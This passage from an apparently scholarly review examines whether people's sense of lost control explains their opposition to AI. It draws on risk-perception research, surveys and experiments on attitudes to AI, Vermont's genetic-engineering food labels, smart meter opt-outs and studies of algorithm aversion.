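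*Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) defends the paradigm by pointing out that most researchers who stopped averaging ratings across participants had also switched from comparing hazards to comparing participants. Either change could have caused the drop in explained variance. When 30 laypeople each rated 34 hazards on 17 qualities, and researchers analysed each person's ratings separately, the factors explained less variance than they did for averaged ratings, but the drop was much smaller than critics usually report. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) argues that the classic factors can also explain differences among participants better than critics had thought. Its two factors were catastrophic potential and social and personal exposure, so it offers little direct support for the role of control.

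Both sides seem to me to be partly right, and the defenders' answer does not help the claim about AI very much.

The theory that people oppose AI because they feel powerless concerns a single hazard, and it predicts that those who feel least in control will be the most hostile. Slovic's map could accurately explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles without showing which people fear nuclear power. Sjöberg's 20% is respectable for individual survey answers, since the Annenberg respondents' views of AI predicted only 41% of the variance in their own views four months later. But all the qualities together explain that 20%, and control is only one of them.

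### Interference with nature, and risks to other people

Sjöberg also argued that the list of qualities had left out an important one, the belief that a technology interferes with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) examined how people perceived nuclear waste and a possible disaster like Chernobyl. This belief predicted perceived risk much better than the usual qualities did. When he put both into the same equation, the usual qualities lost most or all of their predictive power. If he is right, some opposition has little to do with control, and a vote or an opt-out would do little for someone who thinks the technology is wrong in itself.

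Sjöberg's other criticism is that dread is probably a result of perceived risk rather than a cause of it, since people come to dread what they already believe to be dangerous. The same could be true of control, if alarmed people are quicker to call a hazard uncontrollable. But his own factor has the same weakness. Someone who already opposes nuclear power will readily agree that it tampers with nature, and a strong correlation can't show which belief came first.

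Sjöberg did find that control plays a role in how differently people rate risks to themselves and to others. Most people think most risks are larger for others, and the gap is widest where they feel in control, as with smoking. The gap is small for most technologies, but information technology was an exception. In a representative Swedish survey in 1999, people saw its risks as mainly a problem for others, which Sjöberg took to mean that they thought they could protect themselves.

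Americans likewise worry more about what AI will do to other people's jobs than to their own. Sjöberg's account implies that they should feel fairly able to protect themselves from AI, yet most told Pew that they had little or no control over its use in their lives. Both can be true if people feel secure in their own jobs but powerless over how a bank or hospital uses AI. Sjöberg also found that when people feel they have little control, their demand for government action depends more on the risk to themselves than to others. If that holds for AI, widespread worry about other people's jobs may produce less pressure for laws than the polls suggest.

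### Trust and personal control

People who can't control a hazard themselves may judge it by how much they trust the authorities in charge. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) reported a similar pattern for knowledge rather than control. Among 90 students, trust in authorities was associated with lower perceived risk only for hazards the students felt they knew little about. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated the study with 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, who rated 33 risks.

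The preregistered main test did not replicate the original result. People with more trust again perceived less risk, but this relationship was slightly stronger among people who felt they knew more, whereas the original study found it weaker among them. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with perceived risk that was 0.15 standard deviations lower at low knowledge and 0.18 lower at high knowledge. The original result may have been due to chance because the sample was small, but Pauer and colleagues also suggest that the internet has made people less reliant on authorities for information.

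They then looked at personal control. Trust mattered more where people felt less control, with a fall of 0.13 standard deviations at low control and 0.10 at high control. The direction fits compensatory control theory, but the difference is tiny and varied considerably from one risk to another. It was larger for risks that people encountered often. Because this analysis was not specified in advance, the result is little more than a reason to run a new test.

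Participants rated their personal control over each risk from "much less than I would like" to "much more than I would like", so the scale measured their control relative to how much they wanted. Someone who has no control over asteroids and doesn't want any would choose the middle of the scale. The question is therefore closer to Pew's question about wanting more control than to its question about having control.

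The study gives a rare estimate of how well perceived control predicts differences between people in perceived risk. Averaged over the 33 risks, personal control had a correlation of −0.11 with perceived risk, explaining about 1% of the variance. Trust had a stronger correlation of −0.22, explaining about 5%. These averages could hide stronger relationships for some hazards. Differences among the hazards were much larger. People felt the largest shortfall in control over nuclear weapons, which they rated the second-riskiest item after climate change. Smoking ranked third for risk, although people felt they had nearly the right amount of control over it.

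Pauer and colleagues mention AI in their abstract as an example of a complex risk, but it was not among the 33 risks they studied, so their results provide no direct evidence about AI. The nearest items were social media and biotechnology.

*Trust is good, control is better* (2024) reports three surveys with 1,938 participants, which found a similar pattern for the coronavirus pandemic, climate change and the suffering of farmed animals. The kind of trust that mattered was the belief that government meant well, and its link to people's sense of threat depended on how much personal control they felt. Among people who felt they lacked control, this trust was also indirectly linked to less support for policies against the threat and less willingness to act. If the same pattern holds for AI, people who feel powerless might demand less regulation if they trust the government and more if they distrust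 it. Each survey was taken at a single point in time, so the results can't show that trust caused these differences.

### Research since 2024

In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings for 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. The nine classic qualities explained 81.8% of the variance in average risk ratings, which confirms that they work well for comparing hazards. But the division into dread and unknown held up only partly, because one factor dominated. It had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, and some qualities expected to belong to the unknown factor were tied to it just as closely.

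Hussain and colleagues also predicted the ratings without asking about any of the nine qualities. They built a numerical profile of each hazard from a database of the words people think of when they see another word. These profiles alone explained 74.9% of the variance, and adding them to the nine qualities raised the total to 91.0%. Word associations therefore capture much of what makes a hazard seem risky. This leaves open the possibility that people who rate a hazard as uncontrollable are partly expressing a general bad feeling about it.

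The two-factor map of dread and unknown risk also generalizes less well than its reputation suggests, though reviews such as *High impact low probability events* still present it as the standard account. *Public health crisis as a stress test* used American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each, and found that the nine measures did not always divide into those two factors. A scale that means one thing for nuclear power may mean something else for a vaccine. It may also mean different things for different AI products, such as a chatbot and a system for screening job applicants.

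Research on AI itself has paid more attention to influences other than control. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the main factors, and notes a lack of systematic research on how people come to see AI as risky. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared how the public and academic AI experts weigh risks and benefits in judging AI's overall value. The public gave risks about half the weight of benefits, and the experts about a third. On those weights, if more control made AI seem one point less risky to the public, their overall judgement would improve only about as much as if AI seemed half a point more useful.

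## Whether perceived loss of control predicts opposition to AI

People who explain opposition to AI by a loss of control assume three things. The first is that many people feel they lack control over AI. The second is that those who feel this most are more hostile to AI than others with the same politics, job fears and trust in companies. The third is that people would become less hostile if they felt more in control, for instance because they had gained more say over AI.

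### How many people feel powerless

There is good evidence that people feel they lack control over their exposure to AI, since most Americans told Pew that they had little or no control over its use in their lives. In Germany, at least, the fear that AI itself will escape control is no less common. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned in June 2023. About 40% strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable, and another 30% somewhat agreed.

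Many people also feel that they lack collective control, but some of the powerlessness they express in surveys about AI is probably a more general feeling about politics. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked British adults whether the country was losing control over government decisions. Even people who had just read about public services run by human officials averaged 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint.

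People also readily say they are worried about something when a survey asks about it. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, which asked them to rate 16 concerns about AI. The average answer was at least "somewhat concerned" for 15 of them, including people handing over more and more decisions to AI. The exception was the suffering of AI systems themselves. The percentages of people who agree that AI is out of control therefore overstate how many think about it much.

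### Whether the people who feel least control are the most opposed

None of the studies below includes Pew's question about control in the same statistical model as job fears, trust and party. They measured related things, and some of the results are the opposite of what the theory predicts.

In a study published in 2024, researchers asked 1,150 American adults in the spring of 2021 how comfortable they would be with AI managing supermarkets, surgical teams, customer service desks, hiring, firing and other work. They also measured locus of control with six statements adapted from Rotter's scale. People who felt more in control of their lives were less comfortable with AI in every area, even after controlling for age, gender, income, education, race and employment. People who felt that fate or other people ran their lives were more comfortable with it.

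The researchers suggested that people who already feel powerless have less control to give up to a machine. They may also prefer a machine to the humans who currently make decisions for them. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, call this the substitution pathway and cite content moderation research in which distrust of humans sometimes increased trust in AI. Someone who thinks her manager has favourites might welcome software that draws up the shifts.

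The survey is limited as evidence about AI today because it predates ChatGPT and measured a personality trait, not control over AI. Its definition of AI as smart computers that act on their own decisions may also have put off people who like to be in charge. Still, if a general feeling of powerlessness were enough to make people oppose AI, the survey should have found the opposite.

The German study *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) measured general self-efficacy, the belief that one can handle whatever comes up, in 1,100 adults. Self-efficacy was unrelated to how risky, useful or good participants thought AI was. People who doubted their ability to cope, which resembles feeling a lack of control over outcomes, were apparently no more hostile to AI than people who were sure of it.

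Oh, Nah and Yang, in *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*, came closer to measuring control over AI itself. They surveyed 297 people about the AI applications they already used. The more autonomous people thought an application was, the more they felt it threatened their freedom and the more reactance they reported. But they also thought autonomous applications were better at tailoring things to them, and that benefit cancelled out the effect of reactance on their attitudes. People with a stronger sense of agency felt more threatened as autonomy increased, much as people with an internal locus of control were less comfortable with AI.

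These results fit Brehm's theory of reactance, in which people resent losing a freedom only if they thought they had it. Suppose software now assigns work to a freelance translator who used to choose her own clients and to a warehouse worker whose manager always set his tasks. In a survey, both would report little control over AI, but only the translator has lost control over her work.

If that is right, the gap between the control people want and the control they have should predict opposition better than the amount they have. Pauer and colleagues measured this gap, and it explained only about 1% of the variance in how risky people thought various hazards were. But AI was not one of those hazards, and few people had ever had control over most of them to begin with. The relationship could be stronger for AI at work, though none of these studies measured it.

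### Fear of uncontrollable AI and support for regulation

Cremaschi and colleagues fitted a network model, in which each survey answer depends on a few others, and calculated the share of variation in one answer that each of the others accounted for. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable accounted for only 6.1% of the variation in whether people saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, compared with 49.6% for the belief that AI would make everyday life easier and 37.3% for interest in AI. These shares overlap, so they need not add up to 100%.

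Fear of uncontrollable AI was far more important for opinions about the law. It accounted for 87.7% of the variation in whether people thought the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, was strict enough. That figure probably describes variation in the model's own predictions, because it is too large to describe differences between individual answers. Of the people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected the fear. Differences of that size between the groups account for about 9% of the variance in who called the rules too lax, which is respectable for survey research.

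In Germany in 2023, about 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. Fear of uncontrollable AI barely affected whether they did, as there was little variation to explain. The fear was connected much more with how strict people wanted the rules to be than with whether they liked AI.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured innovation or safety, put government or companies in charge, and worked nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation.

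The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable, among those who thought AI risky and among those who expected it to affect them personally. Unpredictability is only a rough stand-in for uncontrollability, since a captain who can't predict the weather may still be able to steer for harbour. Because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals but not people's beliefs, they can't show that finding AI unpredictable made anyone favour safety.

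The same survey offers less support for the idea that people mainly want collective control. People seem to care more about the purpose of the rules than about who makes them. Respondents preferred government to company authority, but the gap was only about a quarter as large as the gap between safety and innovation. For AI in the workplace they had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the companies.

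Support for regulation is also a poor measure of opposition to AI, because people may want safety rules for a technology they like. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, yet their preference for safety over innovation was too small to distinguish from chance.

### The British government experiment

The best experimental evidence on perceived control comes from Wuttke and colleagues, who studied AI in public administration. They started from principal-agent theory, which analyses what goes wrong when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent. Citizens are the ultimate principals of a government, and an AI system that processes their tax returns is a kind of agent. The researchers identified three problems with this arrangement. People may be unable to see how the system reaches its decisions (assessability) or to challenge them (contestability),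 and the state may become unable to manage without the system (dependency).

The study recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, an online panel, and matched them to the British population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant read three short texts, one each about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. Each text began by asking them to imagine how the public service worked. For each service, each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. In one version people did the work, and in the other four AI did it. One of the AI versions mentioned only benefits, such as faster refunds and lower costs. The other three repeated those benefits and added a paragraph about one problem.

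The tax texts show how vivid the added paragraphs were. In the version about dependency, the state had laid off its tax auditors and had nobody left who could find the cause of the AI's systematic errors. In the version about contestability, overworked officials approved the AI's decisions without checking them, and the AI also handled the first round of objections. In the version about assessability, the manufacturer refused to disclose how the AI worked, and critics suspected the AI of favouring wealthy taxpayers.

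After each text, participants answered two questions about trust in government and two about loss of control. The control questions were whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected the participant's life. The first concerns collective control, while the second mixes collective control with control over outcomes. The table gives average scores on a scale of 1 to 7, pooled across the three services, for the 1,198 participants included in the analysis.

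| Version | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about an AI system that worked well increased trust by half a point and the feeling of lost control by about a third of a point. Reading about any of the three problems lowered trust well below trust in human officials and increased the feeling of lost control by about 1.3 points, or 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect by Cohen's standards. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of people who read about a problem wanted government to use less AI. The three problems had nearly the same effect, which suggests that people were reacting more to bad news about AI in general than to the particular kind of control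 they had lost.

Wuttke and colleagues describe a pattern they call "failure by success", in which early gains win people over, governments expand their use of AI, and the problems then become obvious enough to turn the public against it. But each participant read the texts in a single sitting, with a median time of 6.5 minutes, so the experiment could not track whether anyone moved from satisfaction to disillusionment. Surveying users of a real public service before and after it adopts AI would be a much better test.

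#### Why the experiment can't settle the question

The texts about problems made people feel powerless, but they also described a government that makes errors it can't correct, treats people unfairly and possibly favours the rich. A reader who didn't care about control could reasonably want less AI in a tax office like that. To isolate the effect of control, researchers would have to keep the system's error rate and fairness the same in every version and vary only whether citizens could do anything about its decisions. Experiments on opt-outs and human override come closer to that.

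Control and opposition were also both outcomes. Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned the texts, so they can be confident that the texts changed how much control people felt and how much AI they wanted, but they can't show that one change caused the other. If a text about an unfair tax system makes readers feel angry and powerless, opposition and powerlessness will rise together even if neither affects the other.

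The version that mentioned only benefits is the most informative here because its readers felt less in control but trusted the government more. Among them, 23% wanted government to use more AI, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. The researchers interpret this gap as people being satisfied with the amount of AI in the text. If they are right, people can feel a modest loss of control without opposing AI, as long as they get some benefit in return. But some of those readers may have become wary.

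Even good news about AI made people feel less in control, and a pretest with 301 other people suggests this was because they inferred some dependence on AI from its benefits. People who read only about the benefits agreed more strongly that the government could no longer function effectively without AI than people who read about human officials. The difference was 0.81 points, about half the 1.57 points that the text about dependence produced.

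The wording may have inflated the effects too. The tax text about contestability says that "an anonymous machine" makes the most important decisions, and participants then had to say whether anonymous forces made decisions about their lives, so some may have been repeating what they had read. Participants also answered questions about "this country" right after imagining a version of it, so their answers may describe the imaginary country better than the real one.

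The results were also less uniform than the pooled averages suggest. For welfare, the benefits-only text increased felt loss of control by 0.23 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Also for welfare, the texts about dependency and contestability lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points, neither of which was statistically significant. Britons who think the existing welfare system is slow may be more willing to tolerate a flawed replacement, which would again mean that people weigh lost control against what they get in return.

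Finally, the texts explained only about 14% of the variance in felt loss of control, while stable differences between participants explained another 37%. A text can change the average rating by more than a point, but some people will feel powerless whatever they read.

### Experiments on autonomous AI

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people. They described an AI system as autonomous, as sentient (able to feel), as both or as neither. Overall, describing it as autonomous made people find AI in general more threatening but had no effect on the policies they wanted.

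This null result has at least two possible explanations. An autonomous machine can still be controllable, like a driverless taxi that finds its own route but stops when the passenger tells it to. People may also have already wanted regulation so much that a short text couldn't increase the demand. Pauketat and colleagues cite an older experiment in which describing robots as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research, so the null result may not hold for every kind of machine or every policy. Even so, it shows that people can feel more threatened without making stronger political demands.

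Using AI may also change how much control people feel, though probably not by much. In an experiment from *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025), participants wrote about their professional lives with help from a language model. Afterwards, those with jobs felt slightly more in control of their lives and those without jobs slightly less, with both changes well under a fifth of a standard deviation. If the difference is real, whether AI seems to take control away depends partly on the user's circumstances, such as whether they have a job.

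### Other explanations

Perceived usefulness predicts attitudes to AI much better than any measure of control does. Brauner and colleagues gave each participant 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, and asked how risky, useful and positive each would be. When they averaged the answers for each statement, risk and usefulness together explained about 96% of the variance in how positively people rated the statements, and usefulness had more weight than risk.

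The conclusion also holds for individuals, which matters because averages across people can make a relationship look much tighter than it is, as with Slovic's hazard map. Brauner and colleagues also averaged each participant's answers across the 15 statements. A participant's overall view of AI correlated at 0.87 with how useful she thought it was and −0.75 with how risky she thought it was. Usefulness and risk correlated at −0.64 with each other. These figures imply that usefulness and risk together explain about 82% of the variance between people in their overall view, and that usefulness has twice the weight of risk.

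Those numbers still overstate how well perceived benefit predicts attitudes to AI. Averaging 15 answers removes much of the random error in each one, and "useful" and "positive" are nearly the same judgement. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason will probably call it useless too. If people who resent having no say over AI also refuse to see its benefits, perceived control could be working through perceived benefit, and a comparison of correlations would not show this.

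Responses to the individual statements suggest that perceived control may play some role. Participants were most positive about AI improving health, keeping older people company and helping them with their own tasks. Apart from AI misused by criminals, the statements they disliked most were that AI "decides about our death" and "supervises our private life". These two give AI power over people, while in the statements participants liked, it serves them. But deciding who dies is also far more dangerous than helping with a task, so this comparison can't separate control from risk.

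General optimism about science is another strong rival to perceived control as a predictor of attitudes to AI. Flanders and Nungsari analysed World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, who had said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of their answers overall and among the best in every country. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into 11 groups with similar values and backgrounds, without using their views of AI. The share with a favourable view ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups, so most disagreement about AI was between people in the same group.

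Some people also worry more than others. *Study Report* found that all 16 concerns about AI were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and that a single factor explained about half of the variance. This worry extends beyond AI. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* sorted 5,255 Americans into four groups by their views of AI, and the groups who were more concerned about AI also thought that speeding, drunk driving and other hazards on local roads were more serious. Someone who worries a lot will probably say that they have no control over AI, that it will destroy jobs and that the government should stop it. A correlation between feeling a lack of control and wanting the government to stop AI could therefore just reflect how much people worry, and researchers who find one need to check for this.

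Economic fears seem to trouble people more than the prospect of AI escaping human control. Even the Foundation for American Innovation article that makes the case for control reports that voters leaned towards economic disruption when its author, a pollster, asked which of the two worried them more. Job losses were also voters' second-biggest worry about AI, behind the trustworthiness and reliability of the models. In the Clearer Thinking survey, job losses ranked fourth, ahead of handing control to AI. Among Germans who saw AI as at least partly a risk, Cremaschi and colleagues found that fear for jobs was the main hub in a network of linked fears, which included losing control or freedom.

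But these rankings compare jobs with only one kind of control, controllability. The pollster argues that for workers, economic change is closely linked to who is in charge. The top three concerns in the Clearer Thinking survey were misinformation, scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. People seem to worry more about other people using AI to control or deceive them than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac likewise found that Americans worry more about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents.

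Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology companies, trust in government, left-right political position and occupation did not predict support for regulating AI. In the Clearer Thinking survey, gender, age, education, income, politics and five other characteristics together explained 8% of the variance in concern. Biały and colleagues cite research in which people who felt that AI threatened their employment had more negative attitudes to it. These findings suggest that attitudes to AI depend more on what people believe it will do than on their personal characteristics.

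### Verdicts on the claim

The table sets out how well the evidence supports each part of the claim for each kind of control.

| Kind of control | Do many people feel they lack it? | Do those who feel this oppose AI more? | Does changing the feeling change opposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over exposure | Yes | Not tested directly | Not tested by these experiments |
| Control over outcomes | Probably | Little sign of it, and general measures show no link or the reverse | Unclear, because the texts also described unfair treatment |
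| Collective control | Yes, but partly for reasons unrelated to AI | Weak evidence | Possibly, though trust rose in one case when felt control fell |
| Controllability of the system | Yes | They want stricter rules, but their overall view of AI differs little | Probably not for policy, on the evidence of one set of experiments |

It is well established that many people feel they lack control over AI. The only real doubt is how much this feeling matters to them day to day.

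The claim that people who feel less control are more hostile to AI is much weaker. It holds best for AI's perceived controllability, where people who see less control want stricter rules more than they dislike AI. For a general sense of personal control, the best available evidence suggests the opposite, and people used to being in charge may object most. Perceived control probably has some effect of its own, but there is better evidence for the effects of perceived usefulness, optimism about technology and a general tendency to worry.

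Changing people's sense of control has not been shown to change their opposition to AI. Wuttke and colleagues showed that a paragraph about a badly run AI system can make people feel powerless and turn them against AI at the same time. A company hoping to win people over by giving them more control needs to know which reaction came first, because more control will not help much if people object to the system's errors and unfairness. A politician or campaigner could use the effect without knowing this.

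## Whether giving people more control reduces opposition

If people oppose a technology because they feel they have lost control over it, they should oppose it less once they get some control back. Governments have tried giving people more control over genetically engineered food and smart electricity meters, and psychologists have tried it with forecasting software. The results mostly favor the theory, but they are weaker than their reputation suggests.

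### Food labels in Vermont

In July 2016 Vermont became the only US state to make food companies label genetically engineered products. Plain wording such as "produced using genetic engineering" gave shoppers more control over exposure by letting them avoid such food. Several scientific organisations had opposed mandatory labels, and critics feared that shoppers would read them as a warning.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, using three surveys from before Vermont's labels appeared and two from afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 5, average opposition fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont and rose from 3.23 to 3.27 elsewhere. Relative to other states, Vermont's opposition fell by 0.28 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adjusting for age, education,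 party and other characteristics barely changed this estimate. When the researchers also let Vermont and the other states follow separate trends over time, the estimated fall grew to 0.59 points, which they describe as a 19% reduction in opposition.

The 19% that people tend to remember is the least reliable figure in the paper. Kolodinsky and Lusk got it by dividing the fall in opposition by the level of opposition after labelling. Dividing by the level their model implies without labels gives 16%, and using the simpler estimate of a 0.28-point fall gives 7%. The averages from each survey raise a bigger problem.

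| Survey | Vermont (opposition) | Rest of the US (concern) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

By March 2017 the gap between Vermont and the rest of the country was back to roughly its 2014 size. The estimated fall in opposition depends entirely on two surveys, one showing a peak just before the law took effect and the other a dip just after. Vermonters may have grown anxious as the law approached and relaxed once ordinary groceries carried the labels, in which case the effect was real but short-lived. Chance could also explain much of it. Allowing separate trends for Vermont and the rest of the country makes the estimate larger, because Vermont's opposition had been rising and the fall is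 measured against a continued rise.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Interviewers phoned Vermonters and asked whether they supported or opposed genetically modified ingredients in the food supply. People elsewhere reported online how concerned they were that such food would endanger their health over the next two weeks. The method cancels out any constant difference between the two questions, but not a difference in how news changes people's answers. Only one state had labels, so the estimate also includes anything else that changed opinion in Vermont that year. A federal law replaced Vermont's within a month, although labelled packages stayed on the shelves for much longer.

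Kolodinsky and Lusk say they can't tell from their data why opposition fell. They mention a sense of control and trust as possible reasons, but they measured neither. Lusk has suggested trust. As Wallheimer reported for Purdue University, Lusk imagines shoppers seeing the label on a brand they already like and concluding that the ingredients must be fine. If Lusk is right, the labels reduced opposition to genetic engineering because shoppers trusted the brands that carried them, and a label on an unfamiliar product would reduce it much less.

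It is also unclear how many people used the control they gained. Vermonters were no more likely to say they had seen or looked for information about genetic engineering after the law than before it. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found that labels did not change what students picked, even though many disliked the technology. The safest conclusion from Vermont is that the labels did not frighten people, although opponents had predicted they would.

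### Smart meters in the Netherlands and California

Smart meters record a household's energy use and send the readings to the grid operator. In *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, Cuijpers and Koops (2012) describe how the Dutch government tried to put one in every home. Under two bills from 2008, anyone who refused a meter would have faced a fine of up to €17,000 or up to six months in prison. The meters would have recorded electricity use every 15 minutes and gas use every hour, often enough to show when people were at home, and operators could have cut off a household's supply remotely.

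The lower house passed both bills. The Dutch Consumers' Association then paid for a legal study by Cuijpers and Koops, who concluded that compulsory meters with such detailed readings would breach the European Convention on Human Rights. In April 2009 the senate refused to accept the bills unless the government changed them. Senators objected most to the compulsion and the prison sentence. Under the version parliament passed in February 2011, households could refuse the meter, accept it but have the operator stop reading it remotely, accept a limited set of readings, or agree to more detailed ones.

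Few Dutch households refused smart meters. According to Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (2014), a letter from the Dutch economics minister to parliament, households turned down 1.7% of the meters in 2012 and 2013, and operators stopped reading another 0.6%. These figures probably understate reluctance, because that early phase included people who had asked for a meter. According to RVO's *Marktbarometer Aanbieding Slimme Meters* (2021), a survey report from a government agency, 8% of those who received an offer refused in 2020, when operators were offering meters to everyone. Another 2% had the remote readings stopped.

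California customers who did not want wireless meters cited health and privacy among their reasons, according to the state's utility regulator, the CPUC. In February 2012 the CPUC let customers of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), one of the state's largest utilities, keep an analogue meter for $75 plus $10 a month, with lower charges for people on low incomes. More than 92,000 PG&E customers had asked to delay getting a smart meter, but only about 15,000 of them had chosen the analogue meter when Greentech Media published *California Rules on Analog Opt-Outs, Finalizes Smart Grid Metrics*. That was about 0.3% of PG&E's electricity customers and a tenth of the number PG&E had first forecast, according to Greentech Media's *Smart Meter Opt-Out*. About 6,800 people on the delay list phoned to ask for a smart meter.

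Having the option to refuse the meter may have reduced people's opposition, but the numbers would look the same if most people had never minded much, or had minded but did not want to pay. Opting out cost a PG&E customer $195 in the first year, and anyone on the delay list who did nothing got a smart meter. After its first round of calls, PG&E (2012) told the regulator that many customers were frustrated at paying $75 when they already had an analogue meter. Brehm's theory of reactance would predict this frustration, since the company was charging people to keep something they already had.

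Uptake shows how many households wanted to opt out on the terms available. Neither government measured whether the others felt better for having the choice. RVO did ask Dutch refusers for their reasons. The most common were satisfaction with the old meter (17%), possible disadvantages for homes with solar panels (15%), seeing no use for a smart meter (13%) and bad press about its reliability (11%). Privacy, the objection that had stopped the original bills, was not among them. The new limits on readings may have resolved that concern, or privacy may have worried lawyers and senators more than households.

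The choice to opt out was also limited to individual households. Marin County, Santa Cruz and several other Californian local governments had asked about opting out on behalf of their residents. CPUC's *Decision Regarding SmartMeter Opt-Out Provisions* (2014), a proposed decision on permanent fees, rejected the idea and also barred residents' associations from opting out for whole buildings. Households could therefore control their own exposure but had no collective control, which was little use to people who worried about their neighbours' wireless signals. Limiting the choice to households may also have weakened the campaigns, because the people who cared most could pay to opt out.

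#### When governments take the choice away again

In 2014 the Dutch minister considered abolishing the right to refuse a smart meter but decided against it. Consultants had estimated that abolition would lose €29 million, because operators would have to install smart meters for people who would then have them switched off. The minister also cited freedom of choice. But since January 2026 households can no longer refuse to have an analogue meter replaced, according to the climate minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house. They can still have the communication function switched off or choose a digital meter that sends no readings. Households that refuse the replacement face penalties of €300 to €1,650 (Jacobs, *Dutch households that fail to switch to smart energy meters face fines*).

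The government kept the part of the choice that protects privacy but withdrew the option to keep an old meter, which had become valuable to people with solar panels because it can save them money. Their penalties are more than five times as high as those for other households. The change would be a good test of the theory because it takes control over exposure away from people who have had it for years. If the theory is right, refusers should object more now than if they had never had a choice. But people will also object to losing money, so researchers would need to compare households with and without solar panels.

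### Algorithms that people can adjust

The evidence on Vermont's labels and the meters doesn't include a measure of how much control people felt, and both changed several things at once. Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of control. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they know it is more accurate than a human. They called this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm.

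In their first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile, from 1st to 99th, in which real high school students had scored on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They chose between using their own judgement and using a statistical model that they were told was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. The model was the same in every group, so the difference came from being able to change its forecasts. The British experiment on AI in government could not isolate this effect.

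A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much people could adjust the model. Of those who couldn't change it, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Two percentiles is small compared with the typical error of 17.5, and people with that option used only 1.33 on average. People seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it. Those who could adjust the model also earned more, because it was more accurate than they were and being able to adjust it persuaded more of them to use it.

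In a third experiment, people who had used an adjustable model were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to use it again. In the first two experiments, the option to adjust the model changed what people chose, but when asked after forecasting, the groups did not differ notably in how confident they were in the model or how large they thought its errors were.

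It is doubtful how far this carries over to opposition to AI. The participants were choosing a tool to earn a bonus and could turn it down, which a job applicant or a patient usually can't do. Algorithm aversion is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and point out that people already rely on algorithms to choose films, routes and partners. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that most people choose the algorithm if they haven't seen it fail. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred another person's forecasts when they could change them, so the effect of control is not specific to machines.

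Chatbot users have far more control than Dietvorst's participants had, yet many people who use AI every day still worry about it. Control over the outcomes of their own use hasn't led them to accept AI in settings where someone else is the user.

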